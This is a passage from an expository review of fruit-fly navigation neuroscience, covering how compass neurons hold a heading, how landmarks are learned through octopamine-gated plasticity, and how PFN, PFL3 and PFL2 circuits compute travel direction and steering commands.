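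They then proved that a small network can hold a continuous heading if the strength of its excitation is exactly right. They used cosine weights and a rate equation like the one above. A ring of *N* neurons has *N* − 3 suitable values of *J*₁, which for six neurons are 2.4, 4 and 12.

The worked ring has *J*₁ = 4, so it is one of these special cases. The reason can be seen by nudging the bump. Suppose that it is centred on one neuron and that the firing rate of the neighbour on one side rises by a small amount *a*, while the rate of the neighbour on the other side falls by *a*. The first neighbour's weight onto itself is *J*₀ + *J*₁. The two neighbours are 120 degrees apart, so the weight between them is *J*₀ − *J*₁/2. The extra input to the first neighbour is

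(1/6) [(*J*₀ + *J*₁)*a* − (*J*₀ − *J*₁/2)*a*] = (*J*₁/4)*a*

When *J*₁ is 4, the network feeds back exactly *a*, so the change persists and the bump stays where the nudge left it. Rates of 3, 1.5 and 1.5 can become 3, 2 and 1, which puts the bump about 11 degrees to one side, or 3, 3 and 0, which puts it halfway between two neurons. All of these patterns are stable. If *J*₁ is 3, the network feeds back only three-quarters of *a*, and the bump slides back to the nearest neuron. If *J*₁ is slightly more than 4, the change grows and the bump moves away from the neuron.

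The other suitable values work the same way, but with a different number of active neurons. For each value, that number stays the same wherever the bump is, and as the bump moves, one neuron becomes inactive just as another becomes active.

The tuning has to be very precise. If *J*₁ is 1% too low, at 3.96, the network returns only 99% of the change, so the change fades with a time constant of 100τ. If τ were 0.1 seconds, the time constant would be 10 seconds, and after a 30-second pause only about 5% of the bump's displacement from the nearest neuron would be left. The tuning can be less precise in a larger ring. With 16 neurons, *J*₁ has 13 suitable values, and the bump slides more slowly when *J*₁ falls between them. Noise is a separate problem, because if the bump can rest anywhere, nothing pushes it back after a random disturbance.

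It is not clear how a fly could set its synapses so precisely, or whether it needs to. Noorman and colleagues found that other patterns of connection can also hold a continuous heading, so their result does not depend on the cosine weights that Kim, Rouault and colleagues had argued against. But Noorman's model combines all the excitation and inhibition into a few simple terms, while the traced circuit spreads them across several cell types. *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* argues that the simplified circuits in existing models are incompatible with connectomes, and proposes a new model built to fit the known wiring. The very local loops and the compass neurons' own ion channels might also help the bump stay still, which would make exact tuning less important.

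In a 2026 review of the field, Chen and colleagues wrote only that the behaviour of the fly's bump may reflect continuous attractor dynamics. A direct test would be to strengthen or weaken the excitation between compass neurons very slightly. If the fly depends on exact tuning, its bump should then begin to settle at evenly spaced headings whenever the fly stops in the dark.

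## How landmarks are tied to the fly's heading signal

A compass that relies only on the fly's sense of its own turning will drift. If PEN neurons, which move the bump when the fly turns, register every turn as 5% smaller than it is, the bump will be off by half a circle after ten full turns in the same direction. A landmark could correct the error, but not through fixed wiring, because a landmark that lies to the north in one place may lie to the east in the next. The fly has to learn which view goes with which bump position in each new place.

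Landmark signals reach the compass through the inhibitory ring neurons. Each visual ring neuron responds to light in one patch of the fly's view, and its axon runs all the way around the ellipsoid body. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that rats' head-direction cells learn landmarks as their sensory synapses strengthen or weaken. In 2019, two laboratories tested a version of this idea in the fly.

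### A rule that weakens inhibition

Suppose a fly enters a new place. The synapses from its ring neurons have no useful pattern yet, so the turning signal alone positions the bump. A landmark activates the ring neurons that respond to its part of the view. Their synapses onto the compass neurons in the bump weaken, while their synapses onto silent compass neurons strengthen. The next time the fly faces the same way, the same ring neurons fire. They inhibit the compass neurons that were in the bump less than the others, so the bump settles there again.

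A simple version of this rule is

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = η *r*ⱼ (1 − *c*ᵢ − *w*ᵢⱼ)

*w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the inhibition from ring neuron *j* to compass neuron *i*, and *r*ⱼ and *c*ᵢ are the activity of the two neurons. All three range from 0 to 1. η sets the speed of learning. If the ring neuron is silent, the inhibition does not change. If it is active, the inhibition moves towards 0 when the compass neuron is active and towards 1 when the compass neuron is silent.

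As an example, take four ring neurons, which respond to a landmark ahead of the fly, to its right, behind it or to its left, and four compass neurons at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock. All the weights start at 0.5, and η is 0.5. The bump happens to be at 3 o'clock when the landmark is ahead. The fly makes one full turn, pausing once at each of the four headings:

| Position of landmark | 12 o'clock | 3 o'clock | 6 o'clock | 9 o'clock |
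|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.75 |
| Right | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.75 |
| Behind | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| Left | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.75 |

Before the turn, a landmark inhibited all four compass neurons equally, so it carried no information about heading. After the turn, the weakest inhibition runs diagonally through the table. If the bump later drifts to 6 o'clock while the landmark is ahead, it receives inhibition of 0.75 but would receive only 0.25 at 3 o'clock, which favours a move back.

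The position of the trough depends on where the bump was when learning began. If the bump had been at 12 o'clock with the landmark ahead, every weak synapse would be one column further left, and the compass would work just as well. This would explain why Seelig and Jayaraman found that the offset between bump and landmark varied from fly to fly.

### Why the wiring could not show the trough

*Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*, by Plitt, Turner-Evans and colleagues (2025), describes the connections as all-to-all, meaning that each sensory ring neuron synapses onto every compass neuron. Some types of ring neuron are exceptions. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* reports that one wind-responsive type has no direct synapses onto compass neurons, which agrees with recordings in which it had no direct effect on the compass.

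The learning rule needs all-to-all contact, since any view may have to be paired with any bump position. Learning doesn't change which neurons connect, so a map that recorded only those contacts would show the same sixteen connections in the example before and after learning. Turner-Evans and colleagues also found roughly equal synapse counts, which suggests that any trough lies in the strength of the synapses rather than their number.

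To find out whether the trough exists and how it forms, researchers had to record from living flies and change what they experienced.

### Inhibition from some directions only

In *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network* (2019), Fisher, Lu and colleagues measured the voltage of single compass neurons while flashing a bright vertical bar for half a second at random positions around the fly. The random order kept the fly from following the bar, which would have mixed turning signals with visual ones. In almost all of the 73 neurons they recorded, the bar caused inhibition at some positions but not at others. Each neuron corresponds to one column of the table, so this is the unevenness the hypothesis predicts.

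The map from bar positions to compass neurons was orderly within a fly but differed between flies. When the team managed to record two neighbouring compass neurons in the same fly, the neurons responded to neighbouring bar positions. Across flies, a neuron's place in the ellipsoid body did not predict which bar positions inhibited it.

Fisher and colleagues tested whether ring neurons were the source of the inhibition by activating two visual types, R2 and R4d, with light. This inhibited the compass neurons. Chronically suppressing ring neurons with a potassium channel weakened the inhibition that the bar caused. A few compass neurons still responded, probably because the genetic tools did not reach every R2 and R4d cell.

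### Training with two identical landmarks

To change what the flies could learn, the team next let each fly walk in a virtual world with one bar, then two identical bars on opposite sides, then one bar again. In the two-bar world, a half-turn brings back the same view as a full turn, so each view should become linked to two bump positions.

During the 20 minutes with two bars, the bump switched between two offsets about 180 degrees apart. Fisher and colleagues imaged 19 flies. In about half of the experiments, the effect outlasted the training, and the bump either kept switching for several minutes after one bar disappeared or settled at a new offset.

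In separate flies, the team recorded single compass neurons before and after 12 minutes of training with two bars. The responses of 22 trained neurons to the flashed bar changed more than those of 17 neurons from flies that had seen only one bar, though the difference was modest (*p* = 0.043) and only four neurons changed clearly more than any control. Those four were among the neurons whose voltage had varied strongly with heading during training. Across all 22, the strength of this variation accounted for about half of the variance in response change (*R*² = 0.52). Neurons that the bump probably skipped barely changed, although those flies had seen the same two bars. The change therefore seemed to depend on the compass neuron's own activity as well as on what the fly saw.

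### Imposing a new map

*Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes* (Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that tested whether the activity caused the change, which a correlation cannot show. The researchers used a laser to create an artificial bump of activity in tethered, flying flies and showed a scene at a chosen angle to it. They moved the bump through eight positions around the ellipsoid body, spending about two seconds at each, and rotated the scene to match. After five minutes, they turned off the laser and let the fly control the scene again.

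The bump kept the offset that the researchers had imposed, both in 14 flies shown a single stripe and in 10 shown a natural scene. On average, the change in offset did not differ significantly from the intended change. The offset did not shift to match the imposed one in flies that lacked the light-sensitive channel, or when the researchers moved the bump in darkness. Learning therefore required the scene and the bump together.

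The artificial bump was about 13% brighter than a natural one, so the laser may have produced faster or stronger learning than normal. Kim and colleagues also showed flies two stripes for five minutes without the laser, and the offset then moved by about 180 degrees in only 3 of 19 trials. Fisher and colleagues trained flies for longer and saw lasting changes more often, which suggests that natural learning works the same way but takes more time.

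A fly in a new place may not turn through a full circle, so Kim and colleagues tested whether it can learn from a partial view. They limited the artificial bump to half of the ellipsoid body, and 6 of 10 flies adopted the new offset for the whole circle. When they limited it to 60 degrees, 7 of 20 flies did. After this narrower training, flies adopted the new offset more often if the stripe reappeared at a trained position (6 of 13) than if it appeared elsewhere (1 of 7).

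Their model gives a possible reason. If the bump starts in the trained region, the turning signal carries it into untrained regions at the new offset, and the learning rule then extends the trough to match. If the bump starts elsewhere, the old map still holds it in its old place. The ring attractor can sustain only one bump, so one map grows stronger while the other fades.

Kim and colleagues trained the compass so that the stripe drove the bump in the opposite direction to the fly's turning signal. In their simulations, the turning signal eventually corrected this reversed map, but the experiments were too short to show whether the same happens in a fly.

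Tanaka and Portugues report that in zebrafish larvae, too, the relation between landmarks and the heading signal differs between individuals and depends on experience. SyNergy's *Zebrafish compass neurons learn visual anchoring* (2026) reports that stable anchoring requires a projection from the habenula, a small structure on the upper side of the brain. This vertebrate may therefore tie landmarks to its heading signal in a similar way to the fly, despite its quite different anatomy.

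### Remembering a place in the dark

The weakened synapses have to be able to recover, or the inhibition would eventually disappear everywhere. The equation above lets a synapse recover only while its ring neuron is active. In the main alternative, a synapse changes only while its compass neuron is active:

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = η *c*ᵢ (1 − *r*ⱼ − *w*ᵢⱼ)

Both versions can learn the map in the table, but they behave differently in the dark. With no landmark to activate the ring neurons, the first version doesn't change the weights. In the second, the moving bump pushes every weight towards 1. After one full turn in the dark, the weak synapses in the example would rise from 0.25 to 0.625 and the others from 0.75 to 0.875, and further turns would erase the trough.

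Plitt and colleagues let flies walk with a stripe, then in darkness for six minutes, then with the stripe again. Most flies returned to the original offset, but a few adopted a new one. In simulations that used the flies' actual walking paths, the map persisted under the first rule but not the second.

Kim and colleagues used the second rule for most of their simulations, but one of their experiments also favours the first. They showed flies a forest, then an open space, then the forest again. The offset usually differed between the two scenes but returned to its earlier value when the forest reappeared. Under the second rule, learning the open space would have erased synapses from ring neurons that responded only to the forest. The first rule would have left those synapses unchanged, so the fly could store more than one place.

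### From a single stripe to a natural scene

A stripe is easy to locate, but a real scene has many features, some of which look alike. Kim and colleagues showed flies four identical horizontal bars spaced evenly around the arena. The bump could track the scene reliably when the bars were at different heights, but not when they were all at the same height. The compass must therefore receive information about height as well as direction, which fits with each ring neuron's patch of the view being limited in both.

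In *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (2024), Stentiford, Knight and colleagues tested whether such simple visual responses are enough to estimate orientation outdoors. They built a spiking model with 68 ring neurons and gave it videos that included moving leaves, passing people and changing clouds. Starting from random weights, the model learned to link the scenes to headings and could then track its orientation without any turning signal. Flies may have other ways of recognising a scene, but the model worked without them.

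Wiring reveals more about what ring neurons respond to than about what compass neurons have learned. The layout of ring neurons' visual inputs is fairly similar from fly to fly, so researchers can use the wiring of one brain to predict responses in others. Garner and colleagues made such predictions in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* (2024), which Plitt and colleagues cite for the prediction that two further types, R3p and R3d, respond to particular parts of the view. Such predictions need checking in living cells, because when Fisher and colleagues tested ten R2 and R4d neurons, only four had responses that clearly depended on the bar's position.

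### Octopamine as the learning signal

The learning rule requires each synapse to register activity on both sides. A ring neuron's axon passes every compass neuron, so it would need a local signal at each point indicating whether the bump is there. In mammals, the receiving cell often provides this signal by releasing a chemical messenger back onto the axon. Flies have no direct equivalents of several of these messengers, so Plitt and colleagues looked for a third kind of neuron that could provide the signal.

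They considered dopamine and octopamine, an insect neuromodulator similar to noradrenaline, and made ring neurons produce proteins that brighten when they bind one or the other. Dopamine rose throughout the ellipsoid body when the fly turned quickly, so it might affect when the fly learns, but it carried no information about heading. Octopamine formed a local bump that followed the fly's heading.

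The team then looked for the source in the hemibrain, a connectome of much of a female fly's central brain. EL neurons, a group of about 18 cells, receive strong input from compass neurons and send most of their output to nearby ring neuron axons. The EL neurons' synapses are often less than 2 micrometres along the axon from the ring neuron's synapses onto compass neurons. RNA measurements showed that EL neurons can make and package octopamine.

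Plitt and colleagues first tested whether this pathway controls learning by blocking octopamine production in EL neurons. The bump still moved when the fly turned, but it was no more accurate with a stripe visible than in darkness. The flies had lacked this octopamine for a long time, so the result might reflect abnormal development of the synapses rather than a failure of learning.

The next experiment avoided this problem. The researchers again paired an artificial bump with a stripe, but silenced EL neurons only during the pairing. Each fly went through two rounds, with target offsets 180 degrees apart, so the distances of a fly that learned nothing would average 90 degrees whatever its offset. The flies with silenced EL neurons averaged roughly that, while flies whose EL neurons worked normally learned both offsets well.

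Activating EL neurons while showing the stripe also changed the offset, but activating them without the stripe did not. However, this stimulation moved the compass bump too, so the compass neurons might still have been necessary. Plitt and colleagues therefore silenced the compass neurons at the stimulated position while activating the EL neurons there, and the flies still learned the new offset.

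In the equation, *c*ᵢ should therefore stand for the octopamine released near compass neuron *i*, not for that neuron's activity. Normally the two are almost the same, because the EL bump follows the compass bump closely. EL neurons also receive input from PEN neurons, and their bump runs slightly ahead of the compass bump. This lead might compensate for the compass lagging about 0.2 seconds behind the fly's turns.

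These experiments tracked learning through the bump's offset and did not measure the synapses between ring and compass neurons directly. It is also unclear how weakened synapses recover. They might strengthen whenever a ring neuron is active without octopamine, as in the equation, or only when octopamine arrives at the wrong time. Recording the strength of single synapses while varying the delay between the stripe and the octopamine could distinguish these possibilities.

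## How heading becomes travel direction and a steering command

The position of the compass bump encodes the direction a fly is facing, but a fly does not always move in that direction. Wind can push it sideways in flight, and on the ground it can sidestep or back away from a threat. A fly that faces north, moves forward at 10 millimetres per second and drifts east at the same speed is travelling north-east. Many insects track their position by adding up their own movements, which is known as path integration. If they used heading instead of travel direction, errors would accumulate.

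The fly's heading and its goal are both directions in the outside world, but to steer, the fly has to send its legs a command relative to its own body, to turn left or right. Much of the computation for both travel direction and steering happens in the fan-shaped body, a part of the central complex whose columns, from left to right, cover the full circle of directions.

### A vector as a wave of activity

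A row of neurons can represent a vector, which has a length and a direction, as a sinusoidal pattern of activity. If each neuron's position in the row stands for an angle *x*, the pattern

*A* cos(*x* − *a*)

represents a vector of length *A* that points in direction *a*, where the activity peaks. To add two vectors, the neurons only have to add the two patterns at each position. One step north is cos(*x*) and one step east is cos(*x* − 90°). Their sum is 1.41 cos(*x* − 45°), which is a vector 1.41 steps long pointing north-east.

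Theorists suggested this kind of code in the early 1990s. Stone and colleagues (2017) used it in *An anatomically constrained model for path integration in the bee brain*, three years before the fly's hemibrain connectome came out. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023) reports that neurons in the noduli of their model respond to visual motion along two axes, 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead. According to Lu, Behbahani and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, each motion signal then goes to its own population of cells, which add it to a copy of the heading and accumulate the result over time. The model stores the insect's displacement as two separate components and never explicitly represents its current travel direction. Stone and colleagues proposed that the accumulating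 cells were the bee's equivalent of the fly's PFN neurons.

### Four shifted copies of the heading

PFN neurons receive the heading signal in the protocerebral bridge and motion signals in the noduli, and they send their axons to the fan-shaped body. The two types relevant here are PFNd, with 40 cells in the hemibrain, and PFNv, with 20. Each type has a left and a right population, so together they carry four copies of the heading bump.

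Researchers can measure how far the copies shift by comparing where each neuron receives its heading signal with where it sends its output. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* used the hemibrain to make this comparison for many cell types, and found that PFN neurons shift the heading by 45 degrees, in opposite directions for the left and right populations.

PFNd and PFNv neurons converge on 19 hΔB neurons. Each hΔB neuron has its dendrites in one column and its axon terminals half the width of the fan-shaped body away, a shift of 180 degrees. PFNd neurons mostly contact the axon terminals, so their patterns stay 45 degrees to either side of the heading. PFNv neurons contact the dendrites, so the hΔB neurons shift their patterns a further 180 degrees, to 135 degrees on either side.

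The noduli inputs scale each pattern by the fly's movement along the matching axis. Suppose that a fly moves one unit in a direction 30 degrees to the right of its heading. Its movement along each axis is the cosine of the angle between that axis and the travel direction. Where the cosine is negative, the amplitude is zero:

| Axis, relative to heading | Angle to travel direction | Cosine | Amplitude |
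|---|---|---|---|
| 45° right | 15° | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 45° left | 75° | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 135° right | 105° | −0.26 | 0 |
| 135° left | 165° | −0.97 | 0 |

The two remaining vectors both point partly forward, and their forward components add up to (0.97 + 0.26) × 0.71 = 0.87. Their sideways components oppose each other, leaving (0.97 − 0.26) × 0.71 = 0.50 to the right. The sum has length 1 and points 30 degrees to the right of the heading, as it should. If the fly faces 80 degrees east of north, all four patterns rotate by 80 degrees and the sum points 110 degrees east of north. The two backward axes are needed because a fly moving straight back would have zero amplitude on both forward ones.

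### Recording the travel signal

Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found the travel signal in recordings and then used the wiring to explain it. Tethered flies flew in front of a screen with a bright dot that moved as they steered, like a distant sun. Below it, a field of dimmer dots streamed past to simulate movement in one of six directions. The hΔB neurons also had a bump, and its offset from the compass bump matched the simulated direction of travel. When the dots streamed as if the fly were moving backward, the two bumps were about 180 degrees apart.

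The PFN recordings also fitted the scheme. Each population's activity was roughly sinusoidal across the bridge, with an amplitude that depended on the direction of simulated movement. Lyu and colleagues multiplied four cosine waves by these measured amplitudes, shifted them by 45 and 135 degrees, and added them up. The peak of the sum closely matched the position of the hΔB bump, even though they had not adjusted any parameter to fit it. The match was also good when they weighted the waves by the number of synapses and took the exact shifts from the hemibrain. Because the match was good with or without the synapse weights, the test supports the shifts much more than it supports synapse counts as a measure of strength.

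Lu and colleagues, working in parallel on walking flies, used the wiring to build a predictive model with the same numbers of PFNd, PFNv and hΔB cells as the hemibrain. They took the PFN cells' tuning from recordings and set each connection's strength by its synapse count. The model's hΔB bump tracked travel direction whichever way the fly faced. Removing the shift between the left and right populations disrupted this tracking, and removing either PFN type disrupted it more.

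They then imaged the hΔB neurons. Walking flies rarely move sideways for long, so the team made them back away by showing them a dark, looming object. Across 28 episodes of backward walking, the hΔB bump jumped by about 180 degrees on average. The compass bump, imaged in other flies, stayed aligned with the heading.

The two studies disagree on some details. In walking flies, the preferred directions were only 31 degrees to either side of straight ahead for PFNd neurons and 137 degrees for PFNv neurons. If the wiring shifts the patterns by exactly 45 and 135 degrees, the fly in the worked case would register a travel direction of about 19 degrees instead of 30. Lyu and colleagues assumed that synapses on the hΔB axon terminals have more influence than those on the dendrites. Lu and colleagues treated all synapses equally, and their model did worse when they distinguished between the two.

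It is also uncertain whether the hΔB bump encodes speed well enough to represent a full vector. In both studies the bump grew with speed, but mainly when the fly was travelling roughly in the direction it faced.

### Disrupting the vector sum

If the fly adds four vectors, changing the length of one pair should move the sum in a predictable direction. Lyu and colleagues tested this by imaging PFR neurons, which receive their largest direct input from hΔB neurons and have a similar bump. When they silenced PFNv neurons, which should shorten the backward vectors, the bump stayed closer to the heading in flies that saw no simulated movement. Increasing PFNv activity or inhibiting PFNd neurons moved the bump to the opposite side from the heading. When they blocked the output of the compass neurons in walking flies, the PFR neurons still had a bump, but it no longer followed the landmark on the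 screen.

These results agree with the vector model in direction, but they are only an indirect measure of the hΔB signal because PFR neurons have many other inputs. The team also excluded about 70% of the flies in the flight experiments because they flew too poorly.

Lu and colleagues tested whether flies need PFNd neurons for path integration. They put flies in a dark, ring-shaped channel and used light to activate sugar-sensing neurons whenever a fly entered one zone. After the light stopped, normal flies often walked around the ring and then searched back and forth near the old zone. Flies with an extra potassium channel in their PFNd neurons also searched, but often in the wrong place. This links PFNd neurons to path integration, but it doesn't show that hΔB neurons are the reason, because the manipulation affects everything PFNd neurons connect to.

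Stone and colleagues' hypothesis was therefore partly right. PFN neurons combine heading with movement along diagonal axes, as they had proposed from partial anatomy. But the fly has four populations, while their bee model had two. The fly's PFNd neurons also appear to multiply the heading signal by speed, while the model adds the two. Lu and colleagues found no evidence that PFN neurons accumulate movement over time. They suspect this happens downstream of the hΔB neurons, a cell type with no counterpart in the bee model as they describe it.

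The fly uses similar circuitry for other directions. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* (2023) reports that another type, PFNa, converts the direction of an air puff from body-based to world-based coordinates. At the time, nobody had recorded from seven other PFN types.

A freely moving fly can also turn its head relative to its body, and the compass follows the head. If a walking fly senses its movement through its legs, it has to correct for the angle between its head and body. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* proposes a circuit that would make this correction using a head-angle signal in the noduli, but the proposal is a conceptual model based on wiring.

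### Comparing heading with a goal

Horst Mittelstaedt proposed the idea behind the steering circuit about sixty years ago, long before anyone mapped the wiring. He suggested that animals might steer like a servomechanism, correcting their angle by turning at a speed proportional to the sine of the error. Barbara Webb's group, which also produced the bee model, later designed neural networks that could steer this way by comparing a goal with two shifted copies of the heading.

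Researchers then used the wiring to identify PFL3 neurons as candidates for making the comparison. These neurons receive heading signals in the bridge and other signals in the fan-shaped body. Each sends its axon to one side of the brain, where it contacts neurons that control turning. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* (2021) modelled steering using data from fly databases on the connections between compass and PFL3 neurons. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* estimated that PFL3 neurons shift the heading by about 90 degrees, in opposite directions on the two sides. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues later used the same connectome to revise the figure to 67.5 degrees in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (2024).

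The following simplified version shows how the comparison works. Let *h* be the heading, *g* the goal and *s* the size of the shift, with angles increasing clockwise. A right PFL3 neuron, meaning one whose axon goes to the right side of the brain, adds the shifted heading and the goal in its own column *x*. Its firing rate is the square of the sum. The average over all columns is

*R* = average of [cos(*x* − *h* − *s*) + cos(*x* − *g*)]²

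Multiplying out the square gives the two squared cosines and twice their product. Around a full circle, each squared cosine averages ½, and twice the product averages cos(*h* − *g* + *s*). The left neurons have the opposite shift, so

*R* = 1 + cos(*h* − *g* + *s*)

*L* = 1 + cos(*h* − *g* − *s*)

*R* − *L* = −2 sin(*s*) sin(*h* − *g*)

The right-left difference is proportional to the sine of the error. The minus sign means that a fly facing left of its goal turns right, and vice versa.

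The comparison fails without the squaring. Each cosine averages zero around the circle, so *R* and *L* would both be zero for every heading and goal. Adding a baseline would raise them equally, and their difference would still be zero. A linear sum lacks the product of heading and goal, which is the only term that depends on how well the two patterns line up.

With a shift of 67.5 degrees, the formulas give these values. The last column is for PFL2 neurons, a related type that shifts the heading by 180 degrees and sends its output to both sides:

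| Heading relative to goal | Right PFL3 | Left PFL3 | Right minus left | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° left | 1.92 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| 30° left | 1.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| At the goal | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° right | 0.87 | 1.79 | −0.92 | 0.13 |
| 90° right | 0.08 | 1.92 | −1.85 | 1.00 |
| Opposite the goal | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 2.00 |

Squaring isn't realistic for a neuron, because it turns strongly negative input into a high firing rate. But the two sides balance at the goal with any nonlinearity, as long as their shifts are equal and opposite. The size of the shift matters less, because reducing it from 90 to 67.5 degrees weakens the turning signal by only 8%, though it moves the peak of each side's activity closer to the goal.

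### Finding the goal signal

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neural signal that represents the fly's goal. Based on earlier theory, they expected to find it in the columns of the fan-shaped body. FC2 neurons were candidates because they contact PFL3 neurons directly, but according to Westeinde and colleagues, dozens of other cell types also have suitable anatomy.

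Walking flies often hold a straight course at an arbitrary angle to a landmark. When the researchers suddenly moved the landmark by 90 degrees, the compass bump moved by about the same amount, but the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was, and the flies turned back to their old course. This analysis included only 7% of the trials, chosen because the fly had clearly kept its goal. Looser criteria that admitted 59% of trials gave generally the same result.

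They then used a laser to activate FC2 neurons at two places about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The headings that flies adopted for the two places differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the 173 degrees expected from the laser's positions. FC2 activity can therefore set a goal, but the fly may store its memory of the goal elsewhere, because the FC2 bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged.

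### Testing the comparison

Next, Mussells Pires and colleagues recorded the voltage of single PFL3 neurons. The cells fired according to both heading and goal, and the team described their firing rate as

*f*(cos(*H* − *H*ₚ) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*ₚ))

*H* and *G* are the fly's heading and goal, *H*ₚ and *G*ₚ are the cell's preferred heading and goal, and *d* is the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input. The team based the form of the nonlinear function *f* on how real PFL3 neurons convert voltage into spikes. The equation accounted for 95% of the variance in the average tuning curves.

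The scaled-up model includes all 24 PFL3 neurons, with each cell's preferred heading and goal taken from the connectome and the other parameters kept from the recordings. Its turning signal reached zero at the goal, with a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees across goals. This precision comes from the symmetry of the wiring, so it is little evidence of how accurately a real fly steers.

The team also imaged PFL3 axons in walking flies. Activity on each side peaked when the fly faced about 70 degrees away from its goal, which fits the revised shift better than the original 90 degrees. The difference between right and left activity changed about 0.1 seconds before the fly's turning did. Activating the axons on one side usually made the fly turn toward that side, but activating PFL1 neurons, which have a similar shape and different connections, did not.

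Silencing PFL3 neurons slightly reduced flies' ability to keep a heading. Flies learned to face into the wind from six directions in turn, and the researchers tested whether they kept each heading after the wind stopped. Flies whose PFL3 neurons contained a synaptic blocker held 0.55 to 1.33 fewer of the six directions than controls. The genetic tools reached only about 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells, and simulations that silenced 7 to 17 of the 24 gave a similar loss.

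### Facing away from the goal

The turning signal in the table is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal. The slightest deviation would start a slow turn towards the goal. But Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turned quickly when facing away from the goal, so PFL3 neurons alone could not explain their behaviour.

They suspected PFL2 neurons, whose role researchers had so far guessed from wiring. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* suggested that these neurons make the fly walk faster, and *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* (2022) gave them the same role in its model. Stimulating PFL2 neurons instead made flies slow down or step backward, and turn, often in an unpredictable direction. In recordings from 33 flies, PFL2 activity was lowest when the fly faced close to its goal direction and highest when it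 faced the opposite way.

PFL2 neurons send equal signals to both sides, so they can speed up a turn only if the cells that receive them are also nonlinear. Call the PFL2 input *P*. If the receiving cells on each side simply added their inputs, the difference would be (*R* + *P*) − (*L* + *P*) = *R* − *L*, and *P* would cancel. If they squared the sum, it would be

(*R* + *P*)² − (*L* + *P*)² = (*R* − *L*)(*R* + *L* + 2*P*)

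*P* now multiplies the difference *R* − *L*. Westeinde and colleagues estimated from synapse counts that PFL2 neurons contact these cells about four times as strongly as PFL3 neurons do. With that weighting, the formula gives a turning command about six times as strong at 170 degrees from the goal as at 10 degrees, although *R* − *L* is the same at both. In their simulations, which used a different nonlinearity, this boost let the fly correct large errors quickly without overshooting the goal.

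They imaged flies with the calcium sensor in both PFL2 and PFL3 neurons, so their PFL3 recordings were less direct than those of Mussells Pires and colleagues. They attributed the signal mainly to PFL3 neurons because it was highest around the goal, the reverse of what they had seen in PFL2 neurons alone.

Some earlier models had also assumed that PFL3 neurons are inhibitory. Westeinde and colleagues used transmitter predictions from the electron microscope images, which indicated that the neurons release acetylcholine and so are probably excitatory. If they were inhibitory, the fly's stable heading would be where PFL2 activity is highest, and its course would swing back and forth around the goal.

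### From the brain to the legs

In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) traced the steering command to DNa02, a pair of neurons, one on each side, that carry signals from the brain to the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The team recorded from both neurons at once in four flies and found that turning speed rose in proportion to the difference between their firing rates, much as the steering models assume. A preliminary version appeared in 2020, so later modellers could use DNa02 as the end point of the circuit.

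To test whether the compass can drive DNa02, researchers briefly stimulated PEN neurons, which made the compass bump jump as if the fly had turned. Flies often made a real turn to compensate, and in 40% of trials this brought the bump back to its starting position. DNa02 often fired a burst just before the turn. DNa02 also receives signals from sensory pathways that bypass the compass, so a fly can turn towards or away from something without comparing its heading with a stored goal.

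### Remembering the way back to an odour

Researchers had long attributed insects' ability to follow an odour mostly to reflexes, such as turning upwind on smelling it and searching from side to side after losing it. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) found in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* that flies also use a remembered direction. They let tethered flies walk in darkness through a 50-millimetre-wide virtual corridor of vinegar odour, with a steady wind as the only external cue to direction.

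The flies followed one edge of the corridor. They stayed inside for an average of 4.9 seconds at a time and crossed to the other edge in fewer than 4% of visits. Some wandered hundreds of millimetres away, then came back by a shorter, more direct route. Simulated flies that made the same turns and runs in random order took much longer paths back.

A fly that turned upwind by reflex could still follow a corridor aligned with the wind, so the team also tilted the corridor by 45 or 90 degrees. Flies still followed its edge, even when they had to walk downwind to get back to it. When the researchers removed a tilted corridor while the fly was outside it, the fly kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to the odour. It sometimes walked hundreds of millimetres past where the edge had been, so it seemed to remember the direction but not the distance.

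Siliciano and colleagues report that when flies were outside an odour plume, the FC2 bump pointed back towards the plume's edge. Mussells Pires and colleagues had identified FC2 neurons as a goal signal in flies walking a straight course past a landmark. In the plume study, the same cells represented a goal that the flies updated as they moved along the plume.

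## What exhaustive maps of the same circuits cost and returned

The researchers who studied how flies steer had specific questions, but they took much of their wiring data from an exhaustive map, the hemibrain. Exhaustive maps now cover both the fly compass and the retina's motion circuit. Small teams had already traced parts of these circuits by hand, so we can compare what each approach required and what it revealed.

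### The retina traced in full

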